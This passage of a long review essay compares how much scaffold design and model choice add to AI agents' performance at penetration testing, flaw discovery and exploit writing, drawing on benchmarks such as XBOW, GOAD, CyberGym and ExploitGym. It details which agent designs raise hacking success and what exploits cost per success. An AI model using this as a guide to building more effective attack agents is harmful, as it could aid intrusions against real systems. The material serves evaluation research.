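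The ablation partly supports the division into two kinds of failure. On GOAD, better tools made no difference, while the planner and the memory each added one machine. On XBOW, where Type A failures were supposed to dominate, the tool layer added 14 points, but the planner and memory together added 17. The memory's 8 points are especially surprising, because PentestGPT v2 made a median of only 12 model calls per XBOW task. A minority of much longer runs might explain this. Each component's measured gain also depends on the order in which the components were added, since the planner was tested with the new tools already in place.

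With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 did slightly better still, solving 91% of the XBOW tasks in its best trial and 89% on average. Deng and colleagues also entered it, using Claude Opus 4.1, in a live 2025 HackTheBox season, where the machines were newly released and had no published solutions. It broke into 10 of the 13 machines, including all eight rated easy or medium, but neither of the two in the hardest category. No other agent in the study attempted these machines, so the result doesn't measure uplift, but it suggests the agent could work without published solutions.

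The difficulty score can also mislead the agent, because the planner doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar problem from a hopeless one. PlayerTwo, the one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 never broke into, uses a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service and tried to attack it, but the planner dropped that branch after three failures.

### Temporary and lasting features

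Deng and colleagues conclude that some scaffold features compensate for weaknesses that disappear as models improve. Summaries of tool output help a model with a small context window, separate roles help one that follows long instructions poorly, and retrieved documentation helps one that doesn't know the tools. Other features address difficulties in the task itself. However good the model is, an attack on a network involves many possible paths, incomplete information and facts that may become useful much later. On this view, planning and external memory should remain useful, and Deng and colleagues say that better models can't replicate what difficulty-aware planning adds.

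This is a plausible account of why the older scaffolds added so little to GPT-5.2, but their experiments don't test it directly. A direct test would run the same agent on several generations of models, with and without a given feature. The drop in performance from removing the feature should shrink towards zero with newer models if the feature is temporary, and stay about the same if it is lasting. Deng and colleagues compared PentestGPT v2 with the older systems only on models from late 2025, so their results can't show how its planner's value changes over time.

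Comparing results with and without extended reasoning can partly substitute for that test. Extended reasoning raised nearly every system's XBOW score by 6 to 10 points, but PentestGPT v2's average lead over PentestAgent, the best of the older systems, stayed at about 27 points. More reasoning did not make up for the weaker scaffold, though the lead also reflects better tools, not just better planning.

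It is also hard to tell which features are temporary and which will last. PentestGPT v2 retrieves documentation and condenses old context, two of the features that Deng and colleagues call temporary, yet its tool layer still added 14 points with GPT-5.2. They class limiting how much the model reads at once as a lasting feature, based on a test of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy in that test fell from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. If newer models cope better with a full window, this feature will be temporary too.

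Independent tests fit the proposed division somewhat better. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source systems on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, using tasks from the XBOW set. Three of the six systems with knowledge bases did significantly better without them, and one system's score rose from 42 to 57. The usual problem was retrieved material that didn't match the target and misdirected the agent. Knowledge bases still helped with known flaws when they contained tested attack scripts. Larger collections of tools didn't consistently help, but how a system managed its memory had a strong effect. The main comparison used only one model, so it can't show whether any of these effects were growing or shrinking.

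Deng and colleagues' own tests provide stronger evidence against the claim that Type B failures have a cause "largely invariant to the underlying LLM". When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without changing the scaffolds, each of the five systems compromised one more GOAD machine. AISI had also found that newer models made better use of very long runs than older ones in the same type of scaffold.

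Scores changed more on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that recent models could solve most of its hard single tasks but none of its scenarios. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later collected scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of such scenarios, where only a complete attack counts. The completion rates were 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. Different laboratories ran some of these tests and their scaffolds may have differed, although Irregular told Epoch AI that the scores were comparable. Model progress clearly extended to long attacks, but even the best model failed in most runs, which leaves room for a scaffold to help.

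The argument also doesn't show that the scaffold has to provide planning and memory, even if an attack on a large network always requires them. A model with a command line can keep its own notes in a file, and a better model may learn when to abandon a line of attack. A separate planner would then add nothing, even though the task would be as demanding as before.

The claim that some scaffolding features will keep helping would be wrong if a plain agent with a newer model matched PentestGPT v2 on networks like GOAD, given the same budget, or if removing the planner and memory no longer lowered the score. The claim that other features help only temporarily would be wrong if removing retrieved documentation or separate roles still lowered new models' scores as much as old models' scores. Testing either claim would require tasks that the best agents still often fail.

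## April 2026: single agents and teams compared under equal conditions

Teams such as HPTSA and D-CIPHER did better than single agents, but they often also had different tools or prompts and made more attempts. Two studies from April 2026 removed more of these differences. One varied only the model and how the agents were organised, and the other ran 13 published scaffolds on the same model.

### Five ways of organising the same agents

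David and Gervais, who had built MAPTA the year before, ran 600 trials for *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They tested five ways of organising agents with three models on 20 targets, running each combination once with the target's source code and once without. Prompts, tools and limits stayed the same. The targets were ten web services and ten compiled programs, each with one flaw. A run counted as a validated success only if the agent named the right kind of flaw and a conventional program confirmed that the attack worked.

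These were the five organisations:

- **Single agent:** one agent lists suspected flaws in order and tests them one by one until an attack works.
- **Three independent agents:** each does the single agent's whole job without communicating, and the scaffold keeps the best result.
- **Voting team:** three agents each vote for one suspected flaw, and the team tests the winner, then the runner-up if that fails.
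- **Central planner:** a planner lists suspected flaws but passes only the top one to a specialist, and a validator re-checks any success.
- **Hybrid:** one branch tests a planner's top choice, another tests a single alternative, and the scaffold keeps the better result.

| Organisation | Suspected flaws it can test | Validated success | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent agents | Three full lists | 64.2% | $0.092 | $0.143 |
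| Hybrid | Two | 51.7% | $0.080 | $0.155 |
| Single agent | One full list | 50.8% | $0.029 | $0.058 |
| Voting team | Two | 45.8% | $0.097 | $0.212 |
| Central planner | One | 36.7% | $0.042 | $0.115 |

(The costs per run are calculated from the published costs per success.)

The three independent agents did best, but they share no information, so their scaffold adds little more than three attempts and a way to recognise which one worked. Consistent with this, they cost 3.1 times as much per run as the single agent. The study's "equal budget" was a limit on each run, so the organisations did not spend equal amounts. The fairest comparison would have been with how often the single agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. David and Gervais did not report that figure, but it would probably have been close to 64%.

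The gain from using three agents instead of one was clearest without source code, where the success rate rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. The 95% confidence interval for that 20-point gain is 8.3 to 33.3 points. With source code, the gain was 6.7 points, with an interval of 0 to 15.

The smaller gain is partly a ceiling effect. With source code, all 15 runs succeeded on nine of the 20 targets and all 15 failed on four. Those four failures limited the best possible score to 80%, and the three independent agents reached 75%. Agents named the right flaw in 49 of the 60 runs on those four targets, but no run, whether it used one agent or several, produced an attack that the checker confirmed.

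### Why the central planner did badly

The success rates roughly follow the number of suspected flaws each organisation could test. The central planner could test only one, so a wrong first guess ended the run, even when the right answer was second on its list. The validator couldn't help because it could only re-check the flaw the planner had chosen. On the seven targets where results varied with source code, the central planner succeeded in 5 of 21 runs, the single agent in 14 and the three independent agents in 18.

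This is evidence only against a planner that can't revise its plan. HPTSA's manager and D-CIPHER's planner could both revise theirs as results came in. The targets also needed very little planning. The longest had 44 lines of code, and each had one flaw at a known address. A planner is supposed to help with long attacks that have many possible routes, and this study didn't include any.

The best organisation scored 27.5 points higher than the worst, while the three models were only 4.5 points apart (52.0% for Kimi K2, 50.0% for GPT-5.2 and 47.5% for Claude Opus 4). Organisation therefore mattered more than the choice among these models, but this is little evidence of how a much weaker or stronger model would have done. The task mattered even more, as agents scored 34 points higher with access to the source code and 49 points higher on web services than on compiled programs.

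Research outside hacking also suggests that some of the advantage of teams comes from extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families.

Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its original source. An agent that receives another agent's summary therefore can't have more information about the original material than an agent that has all of it. But the theorem doesn't cover how well a model uses the information it has. In a long attack, an agent with the complete record may still overlook the important line, which is the problem that planners and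 separate contexts were meant to solve.

### Thirteen scaffolds on one model

Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source scaffolds on DeepSeek V3.2, leaving each as its developers had built it. As baselines, they also ran two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, on DeepSeek, giving both the same short prompt and tools. More than 15 people spent over four months reading more than 1,500 logs from the experiments.

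The test consisted of 22 XBOW tasks, and each system attempted every task twice. A flag earned two points on an easy task, three on a medium one and five on a hard one. The maximum score was 130.

| System | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1ao | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
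| SickHackShark | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| **Kimi CLI baseline** | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| **Claude Code baseline** | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT (adapted to run without a human) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

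The coding agents beat nine of the 13 specialised scaffolds. The ranking on hard tasks is much less certain than the rest, because all 15 systems together found only 14 flags in 120 attempts, and LuaN1ao leads by only one flag.

Two of the specialised scaffolds were built on the baselines, so they give the clearest test of what specialisation added. XBow-Competition runs on Kimi CLI, adds a library of hacking skills and a longer prompt, and scored 5 points more than plain Kimi CLI. Tinyctfer runs on Claude Code and scored 1 point less than plain Claude Code.

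CTFSOLVER, the winner, is officially a multi-agent system. One agent explores the website and suggests possible attacks, then several identical agents pursue different suggestions at the same time until one succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe this as closer to several single agents running in parallel than to a team. The best performer in both studies was therefore a set of agents that worked almost independently, though CTFSOLVER gives each a different starting idea.

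Even so, CTFSOLVER used an average of 1.54 million tokens per success on medium tasks, close to XBow-Competition's 1.52 million. A single agent sends its whole history to the model on every turn, so later turns use many more tokens than early ones, while CTFSOLVER's agents each stop after 30 turns and keep a short history. These averages leave out failed runs, so they understate how many tokens an attacker would use.

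### When extra knowledge hurts

Peng and colleagues also took six of the scaffolds that had knowledge bases and ran them again without these. The last column converts the change in points into flags, out of 44 attempts by each system:

| System | With knowledge base | Without | Change in points | Change in flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 | +7 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | +7 | +2 |
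| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 | +2 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 | 0 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 | −2 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 | −2 |

Only Cruiser's change is large. LuaN1ao's rise from 83 to 90 comes from one easy flag and one hard one. Peng and colleagues call the improvements of LuaN1ao and CyberStrikeAI significant and XBow-Competition's loss limited, although each is a difference of only two flags. The table is better evidence that these knowledge bases rarely helped than that they usually did harm.

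The logs show how retrieval can hurt an agent's performance. Cruiser's knowledge base contained examples of common passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it often got stuck at the login page. Without the examples, it worked out the correct username and password. In another task, two systems retrieved advice on forging login tokens when the real flaw was in a form. Both eventually dropped the idea, but XBow-Competition spent a long time on it first. In a third task, an agent retrieved material on the right type of flaw, but it didn't cover the unusual variant used in the task. When the standard attacks failed, the agent concluded that the flaw was of another type.

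Most agents seldom consulted their knowledge bases. LuaN1ao did so in half of its 44 runs, usually once, and Cruiser in only nine. Bad retrievals would have had to ruin most of those nine runs to make Cruiser miss seven flags, so luck may explain part of its improvement too.

CTFSOLVER automatically ran tested attack scripts from its knowledge base against every page it found, instead of waiting for the model to ask for advice. One task involved a publicly known flaw in the Apache web server, and CTFSOLVER had a script for it. It solved the task in both runs with the script and in neither run without it. In 17 of the 30 runs on this task across all 15 systems, the system identified the flaw but could not exploit it.

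Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, found large gains from this kind of knowledge. They tested five scaffolds on 50 publicly known web flaws, using Gemini 3 Pro and a knowledge base of verified attack templates. When an agent failed to identify a flaw, the researchers told it what the flaw was. The templates raised every scaffold's success rate, by 8 to 24 percentage points. The rate for CyberStrikeAI, which had done slightly better without its own knowledge base in April, rose from 58% to 80%.

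The two results are compatible. The XBOW tasks were mostly original, so a general knowledge base seldom contained the right answer, whereas Yu and colleagues used known flaws and supplied templates for exploiting them. Their gains show how useful a matching template is, but not how often an attacker would have one. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) tested an intermediate case, giving Claude Code a searchable index of more than 14,000 attack modules, scanning scripts and templates. The index made the agent more efficient, but a conventional planning program that chose from predefined actions helped more.

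### More tools, same score

Extra tools made little difference to CyberStrikeAI. When Peng and colleagues increased its tools from 30 to 115, its score rose from 55 to 58. It gained two easy flags and one hard one but lost two medium ones.

With fewer tools, the agent wrote more of its own Python, which made up 11% of its tool calls on easy tasks and 29% on medium ones. It sometimes overlooked the right tool when it had more to choose from. On a task that required running a script in another user's browser, the larger collection included a tool made for that type of flaw, but the agent never used it and spent nearly all of its turns on general-purpose tools.

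In Deng and colleagues' earlier tests, by contrast, PentestGPT v2's tool layer added 14 points on XBOW, perhaps because its input checks and documentation made the tools easier to use.

### Memory

After reading the logs, Peng and colleagues concluded that memory was the main difference between good and bad scaffolds. Several weaker scaffolds discarded useful information. CHYing kept only its last ten messages, so it lost its early findings and repeated old attempts. H-Pentest began summarising as soon as its history reached 6,400 tokens, before it was clear which clues mattered.

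Stored information is useful only if the agent sees it again. Tinyctfer's model wrote in its notebook often but read it in only two runs. In one, it did so at the very end, and in the other, the agent returned to a failed attack because of an old note. SickHackShark avoids this problem by putting its notes into every prompt. LuaN1ao keeps a graph of tasks and a second graph that links evidence to conclusions, and its agents receive the relevant parts automatically.

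One task required the agent to upload a file through one flaw and make the server run it through another. Only 5 of 30 runs succeeded, one each by SickHackShark, LuaN1ao, CTFSOLVER, Kimi CLI and Claude Code. The last two have no special memory. Peng and colleagues still credit the explicit records that SickHackShark and LuaN1ao keep, because these agents also recognised in their failed runs that the two flaws belonged together. That is a reasonable reading of the logs, but the success counts alone don't support it.

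XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI have no such records. All three failed the task both times with DeepSeek but solved it consistently with Claude Opus 4.6. On this task at least, the stronger model didn't need the explicit memory that might have helped a weaker one.

These scaffolds differ in many ways, so logs can't establish how much memory matters, but ablations can test it more directly. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) removed the long-term memory from a multi-agent system and found that performance dropped substantially, particularly on CyberGym, a test based on flaws in real software. This memory carries lessons from one task to the next, unlike notes kept during a single attack.

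In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) studied memory within a single long attack. They gave two open models known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and up to 2,000 turns to exploit each one. The scaffold used compaction, and in some of its summaries the model declared a goal impossible that the agent had not yet reached. Agents with such a summary went on to reach the goal about half as often as agents without one. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rates were 10.6% with such a summary and 21.8% without.

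That alone doesn't show that the summaries caused the failures, because a model is more likely to call a goal impossible when the run is already going badly. Kang and colleagues therefore changed the scaffold. They instructed the model to record such judgments as unproven by writing that it had not yet found a way. They also had the scaffold restart from a summary whenever the model kept trying to stop.

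The score on 21 of the tasks was the share of 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary code, that the agent reached in at least one of three runs. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 32.4% when the scaffold let it stop at any point, 53.3% when the scaffold told it to continue and used ordinary summaries, and 67.0% with the new version. The first increase came mostly from the model doing more work, since it had usually stopped long before its limit. The second increase, of 13.7 points, is better evidence that memory helps, although it came from two changes made together.

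### How a scaffold gets in the way

A scaffold can make a model worse by giving it bad advice, losing information or restricting what it can do. Claude Code let its model send a request from the command line and immediately read the website's reply, while Tinyctfer made its model write and run a Python script for the same test, which took longer and left more room for mistakes. On one task, the website's error message listed the characters it was blocking. Claude Code kept that message in its record, but Tinyctfer recorded only that the attempt had been blocked, so its model didn't have the information it needed for the next attempt.

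Using a team of agents can also add work. H-Pentest's three supervisors sometimes made conflicting suggestions. In the system called sub-agent, the executor reported so little about its failures that the planner kept assigning nearly the same task. That system's successful runs on hard tasks averaged 801 tool calls.

Another common problem was stopping too soon after mistaking other text for the flag. One website displayed an encoded string that decoded to a joke about "script kiddies" (unskilled hackers), and three systems submitted it as the flag. Peng and colleagues list such errors in six of the 13 scaffolds, though they give the number as eight in their introduction. Better models did not eliminate these errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each made the same mistake on that task.

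Some failures came from the scaffold rather than the model. CHYing's monitoring code mistook a placeholder in the model's text for a flag and submitted it automatically. SickHackShark had already combined the two flaws in the upload task, but it stopped when its own test message came back looking like a flag. In a competition, the scaffold could submit a suspected flag and continue if the server rejected it, but an attacker on a real network has no such server for checking whether the job is finished.

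### The same scaffold with other models

To see whether the results depended on DeepSeek, Peng and colleagues ran two of the scaffolds with four other models:

| Model | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER | CTFSOLVER's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 | +7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 | −10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77 | 88 | +11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 68 | 91 | +23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 | +19 |

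The choice of model changed scores here by up to 44 points in XBow-Competition and 32 in CTFSOLVER, so the 4.5-point range in David and Gervais's study was evidently not typical. CTFSOLVER's lead was smaller with Claude Opus 4.6 than with DeepSeek, but it ranged from −10 to +23 points across the five models, so no single number describes what it adds.

Some of this variation comes from rules that suit one model and not another. XBow-Competition ends a run when the model replies without calling a tool. GPT-5.2 sometimes did this after about 20 of its 100 turns, often before it had explored the website properly. CTFSOLVER limits each of its parallel agents to 30 turns, which was too few for Gemini. On the upload task, Gemini had found the flaw and where to attack it when its turns ran out. Gemini scored no points on the hard tasks in CTFSOLVER, but 15 in XBow-Competition, which allows longer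 runs.

Whether a scaffold works as a team can depend on the model. XBow-Competition lets its main agent hand work to a helper, but DeepSeek never did so, and Peng and colleagues therefore classed the system as a single agent. When they switched to Claude Opus 4.6, the main agent began delegating on some of the harder tasks. In one task, it handed the attack to a helper that started with an empty history, and the helper succeeded.

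## 2025 to 2026: finding and exploiting flaws in real software

In most of the exercises so far, the agent knew there was a flaw to exploit, and it could prove success by capturing a flag or compromising a machine. But a real software project may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, nearly all of them harmless, and an agent that finds nothing can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none.

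Real software has no flag to capture, so the usual proof of success is a crash or a working exploit. An attacker must find a flaw (discovery), write an input that triggers it, usually crashing the program (reproduction), and turn the crash into something useful, such as running commands on the machine (exploitation). Many tests start partway through this sequence, so a high score may be little evidence that a model can do the earlier steps.

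### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,507 known memory errors from 188 open-source projects. In the main test, an agent gets a short description of a flaw and the project's source code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, and the median description is 24 words long. An input counts only if it crashes the program before the fix but not the fixed version, which shows that it triggered the intended flaw rather than another bug.

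Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, in one of the few tests on real code to compare scaffolds on the same model. Each task cost about $2 on average. The model reproduced 7.2% of the flaws with EnIGMA, 7.4% with the coding agent Codex, 9.0% with the Cybench agent and 9.4% with OpenHands, another coding agent. EnIGMA and the Cybench agent, which came from CTF research, had no clear advantage over the two ordinary coding agents.

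The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Eleven models in OpenHands, with up to 100 turns and mostly without extended reasoning, scored from 0.1% to 17.9%, with Claude Sonnet 4 the highest. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% with high effort.

The four scaffolds together succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks, counting every task that at least one of them solved. That is nearly twice the best individual score, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. But some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the four scaffolds had four tries at each task and were compared with a single run of OpenHands.

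### From 28% to 53% on CyberGym

In late 2025, depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reported a success rate of about 53%, compared with the 28% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. depthfirst sells AI security systems, so it has an interest in showing that agent design matters. Its account is nevertheless unusually informative, because it gives the score after each change on a set of 50 development tasks:

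| Cumulative change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| Switch to GPT-5 | 30% |
| Explain how the test program runs the inputs | 38% |
| Let the agent edit and recompile the program | 41% |
| Add a second agent that traces data through the program | 48% |
| Let the main agent start helpers for small jobs | 51% |

The scaffold accounts for only part of the rise from 28% to 53%, because switching models added 8 points. The later changes added 21 points, and the first of them was only an explanation in the prompt. Without it, the agent would submit a plausible input, see no crash, decide the test was broken and stop exploring. Glazunov and Brand had also got a large gain by telling a model something basic about its task.

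Each step in the table accounts for only one to four of the 50 tasks, so the steps' order of importance is uncertain. The final score is more reliable because it comes from about 1,320 other tasks. But depthfirst does not report a baseline score on those tasks, or its system's token budget, cost or number of attempts.

depthfirst also changed the test conditions. In the standard setup, the agent sends each input to a separate server and sees only the program's output. The company put the agent on the same machine as the program, so it could add debugging messages, recompile the code and try up to 50 inputs at once. The final check used the original program, so the agent couldn't cheat by inserting a crash. The company also left out about 130 tasks with a less consistent format. It acknowledges that its score isn't directly comparable with those of more general agents.

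Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. hugobowne's *CyberGym*, which summarises results from Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists 51%:

| Model | Scaffold | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenHands | 300 tasks, 100 turns, high reasoning effort | 22% |
| GPT-5 | depthfirst's multi-agent system | About 1,320 tasks, altered environment, budget not given | 53% |
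| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's test setup | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's test setup | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's test setup | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each | 83% |

According to hugobowne's *Section 3*, Anthropic ran these tests without extended reasoning, though the models had a "think" tool for reasoning between actions. A newer model came within a few points of depthfirst's specialised system, and the next two models passed it. Anthropic sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers.

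depthfirst replied that better models and better systems are additive, so Opus 4.5 would do better still inside its system. That could well be true, but it needs a test, because the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. CyberGym is no longer a good place to run that test. By June 2026 Epoch AI considered it essentially saturated, and estimated that about 5% of its descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw.

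### Big Sleep and the AI Cyber Challenge

Google's Big Sleep, the successor to Project Naptime, was an early success outside benchmarks. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an unknown memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The researchers gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related flaws that were still there. Starting from a known change narrows the search considerably, so the scaffold and its operators contributed to the discovery. A single find also gives no success rate, so it can't be used to measure uplift.

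The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used far more scaffolding. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects without human help. The organisers had planted most of these flaws. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, and also found 18 real ones. The average cost was about $152 per task.

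The finalists used different commercial models and combined them with conventional techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds the target many altered inputs until something crashes. Fuzzing can find flaws without a language model. The totals therefore show what whole systems could do in 2025, but not how much the models contributed or how the same models would have done in a plain agent.

### Claude Mythos Preview

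In April 2026, Anthropic used a much simpler scaffold to look for unknown flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. It ran the model in Claude Code, inside an isolated container that held the project's source code, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated files by how likely they were to contain bugs, so that separate runs could start in different places. Another run then checked each reported flaw. The scaffold still organised the search, but the model made most of the decisions.

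Anthropic compared models more clearly in its later work on "N-days", flaws that have a public fix but remain on machines that haven't installed it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models the same scaffold, whose only tools were a shell and a text editor.

For Firefox, the agents received 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine and had three attempts at each, with 3 million tokens per attempt. They then had another three attempts, with the same budget, to turn each crash into an exploit. For Windows, they had three attempts at each of 21 kernel flaws and no source code. The strongest public model and Mythos Preview compare as follows:

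| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: flaws reproduced (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: flaws reproduced (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: exploits giving full control | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were similarly good at producing crashes, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning them into exploits. It was also more consistent. In a further test with 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, it reproduced seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

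The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. At that price, an attacker needs access to the model but not much money.

Although the agent's tools were minimal, it had other help. It could tell from the fix roughly where the flaw was. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues also supplied a reconstruction of the source code, a list of changed functions, and scripts that ran the agent's code on a test machine and reported crashes. Both models had all of this, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it probably raised both scores.

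The experiment also doesn't rule out that a better scaffold could have closed the gap. In several Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 obtained the main components of an exploit but failed to combine them. A planner might help with that kind of problem. Xiao and colleagues thought that models with a good enough harness had probably been able to write N-day exploits for some time.

### Was it the model or the system?

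The Mythos announcement started a dispute about what gives an AI its advantage in finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that the advantage lies in the system around the model. He is chief scientist of AISLE, a company that builds such systems. His evidence was that small open models could reproduce much of the analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that all eight models he tested detected the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

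But AISLE's *System Over Model* acknowledges that the models in this test already had the right code and context. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in an operating system.

For example, suppose a project has 1,000 files, one of which contains a flaw. A model recognises flawed files 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If we show it only the flawed file, it looks excellent. If it scans the whole project, it will probably find the flaw but will also raise about 50 false alarms that someone has to check. A model that flagged every file would score 100% on the first test, even though its flags would be useless for locating the flaw in the project.

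CyberGym gives a real measure of how much such help is worth. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in OpenHands with four amounts of information:

| What the agent received | Target flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Source code only | 3.5% |
| Source code and description | 9.4% |
| The above and a record of where the program crashed | 13.1% |
| The above and the fix | 17.1% |

With the same model and scaffold, the extra information multiplied the success rate by almost five. The best of the four scaffolds scored only 1.3 times as high as the worst. The first row somewhat understates discovery, because an agent that found a different flaw got no credit.

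AISLE's second test addressed part of this objection. Its open-source pipeline, nano-analyzer, uses a small model to scan a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE reports that the pipeline detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. A small model is cheap enough to run on every file, so a system can partly replace good judgment about where to look by scanning everything.

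An independent attempt to repeat this had mixed results. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running the pipeline with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-31b-it, on one FreeBSD subsystem of about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result. Limiting the scan to the right 50 files also gave the models a considerable head start.

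AISLE later pointed out that it and Anthropic had each received credit for three FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle. That is better evidence than recognising a known flaw, because nobody had told AISLE what the flaws were. It still doesn't settle the question, since the two companies may have spent very different amounts and used different models.

There is also good evidence that the choice of model matters. Wang and colleagues used OpenHands to look for unknown flaws in 431 current open-source projects, giving the agent only the code. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, found 22. Both used the same scaffold, so the better model probably explains most of the difference.

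Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting flaws, but no clear evidence of a leap in finding them. In May 2026, serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that other AI scanners had already examined.

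A fair test would give every model the same code without marking where the flaws are. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a benchmark from the blog "I've done some things", does this with nine flaws that Mythos had found. Several models could identify each flaw when pointed directly at it, and the benchmark tests whether they can do so without the hint. To separate the effect of the model from that of the system around it, someone would also have to run a small model and Mythos each in a plain agent and in a specialised pipeline, with equal budgets.

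Being able to exploit flaws also helps a model find them, because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. Checking findings has become a serious bottleneck. By November 2026 Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings, but only 217 had a recorded fix, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

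### ExploitGym

In May 2026, *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, tested exploitation on a much larger scale. The benchmark has 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must get unauthorised code to run and use that code to read a secret flag. A second agent checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

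Each model ran in an ordinary coding agent, with one attempt of up to two hours per flaw and no special tools for exploitation. Standard defences were off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The costs per success below use the study's cost estimates for all runs:

| Model | Scaffold | Flaws exploited | Cost per success | Still exploited with defences on |
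|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | – | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | $259 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | $423 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | $1,303 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | $675 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | $436 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | $1,435 | 0 |

In Claude Code, the number of exploited flaws ranged from 4 to 157 depending on the model. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but that file seems unlikely to explain its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6.

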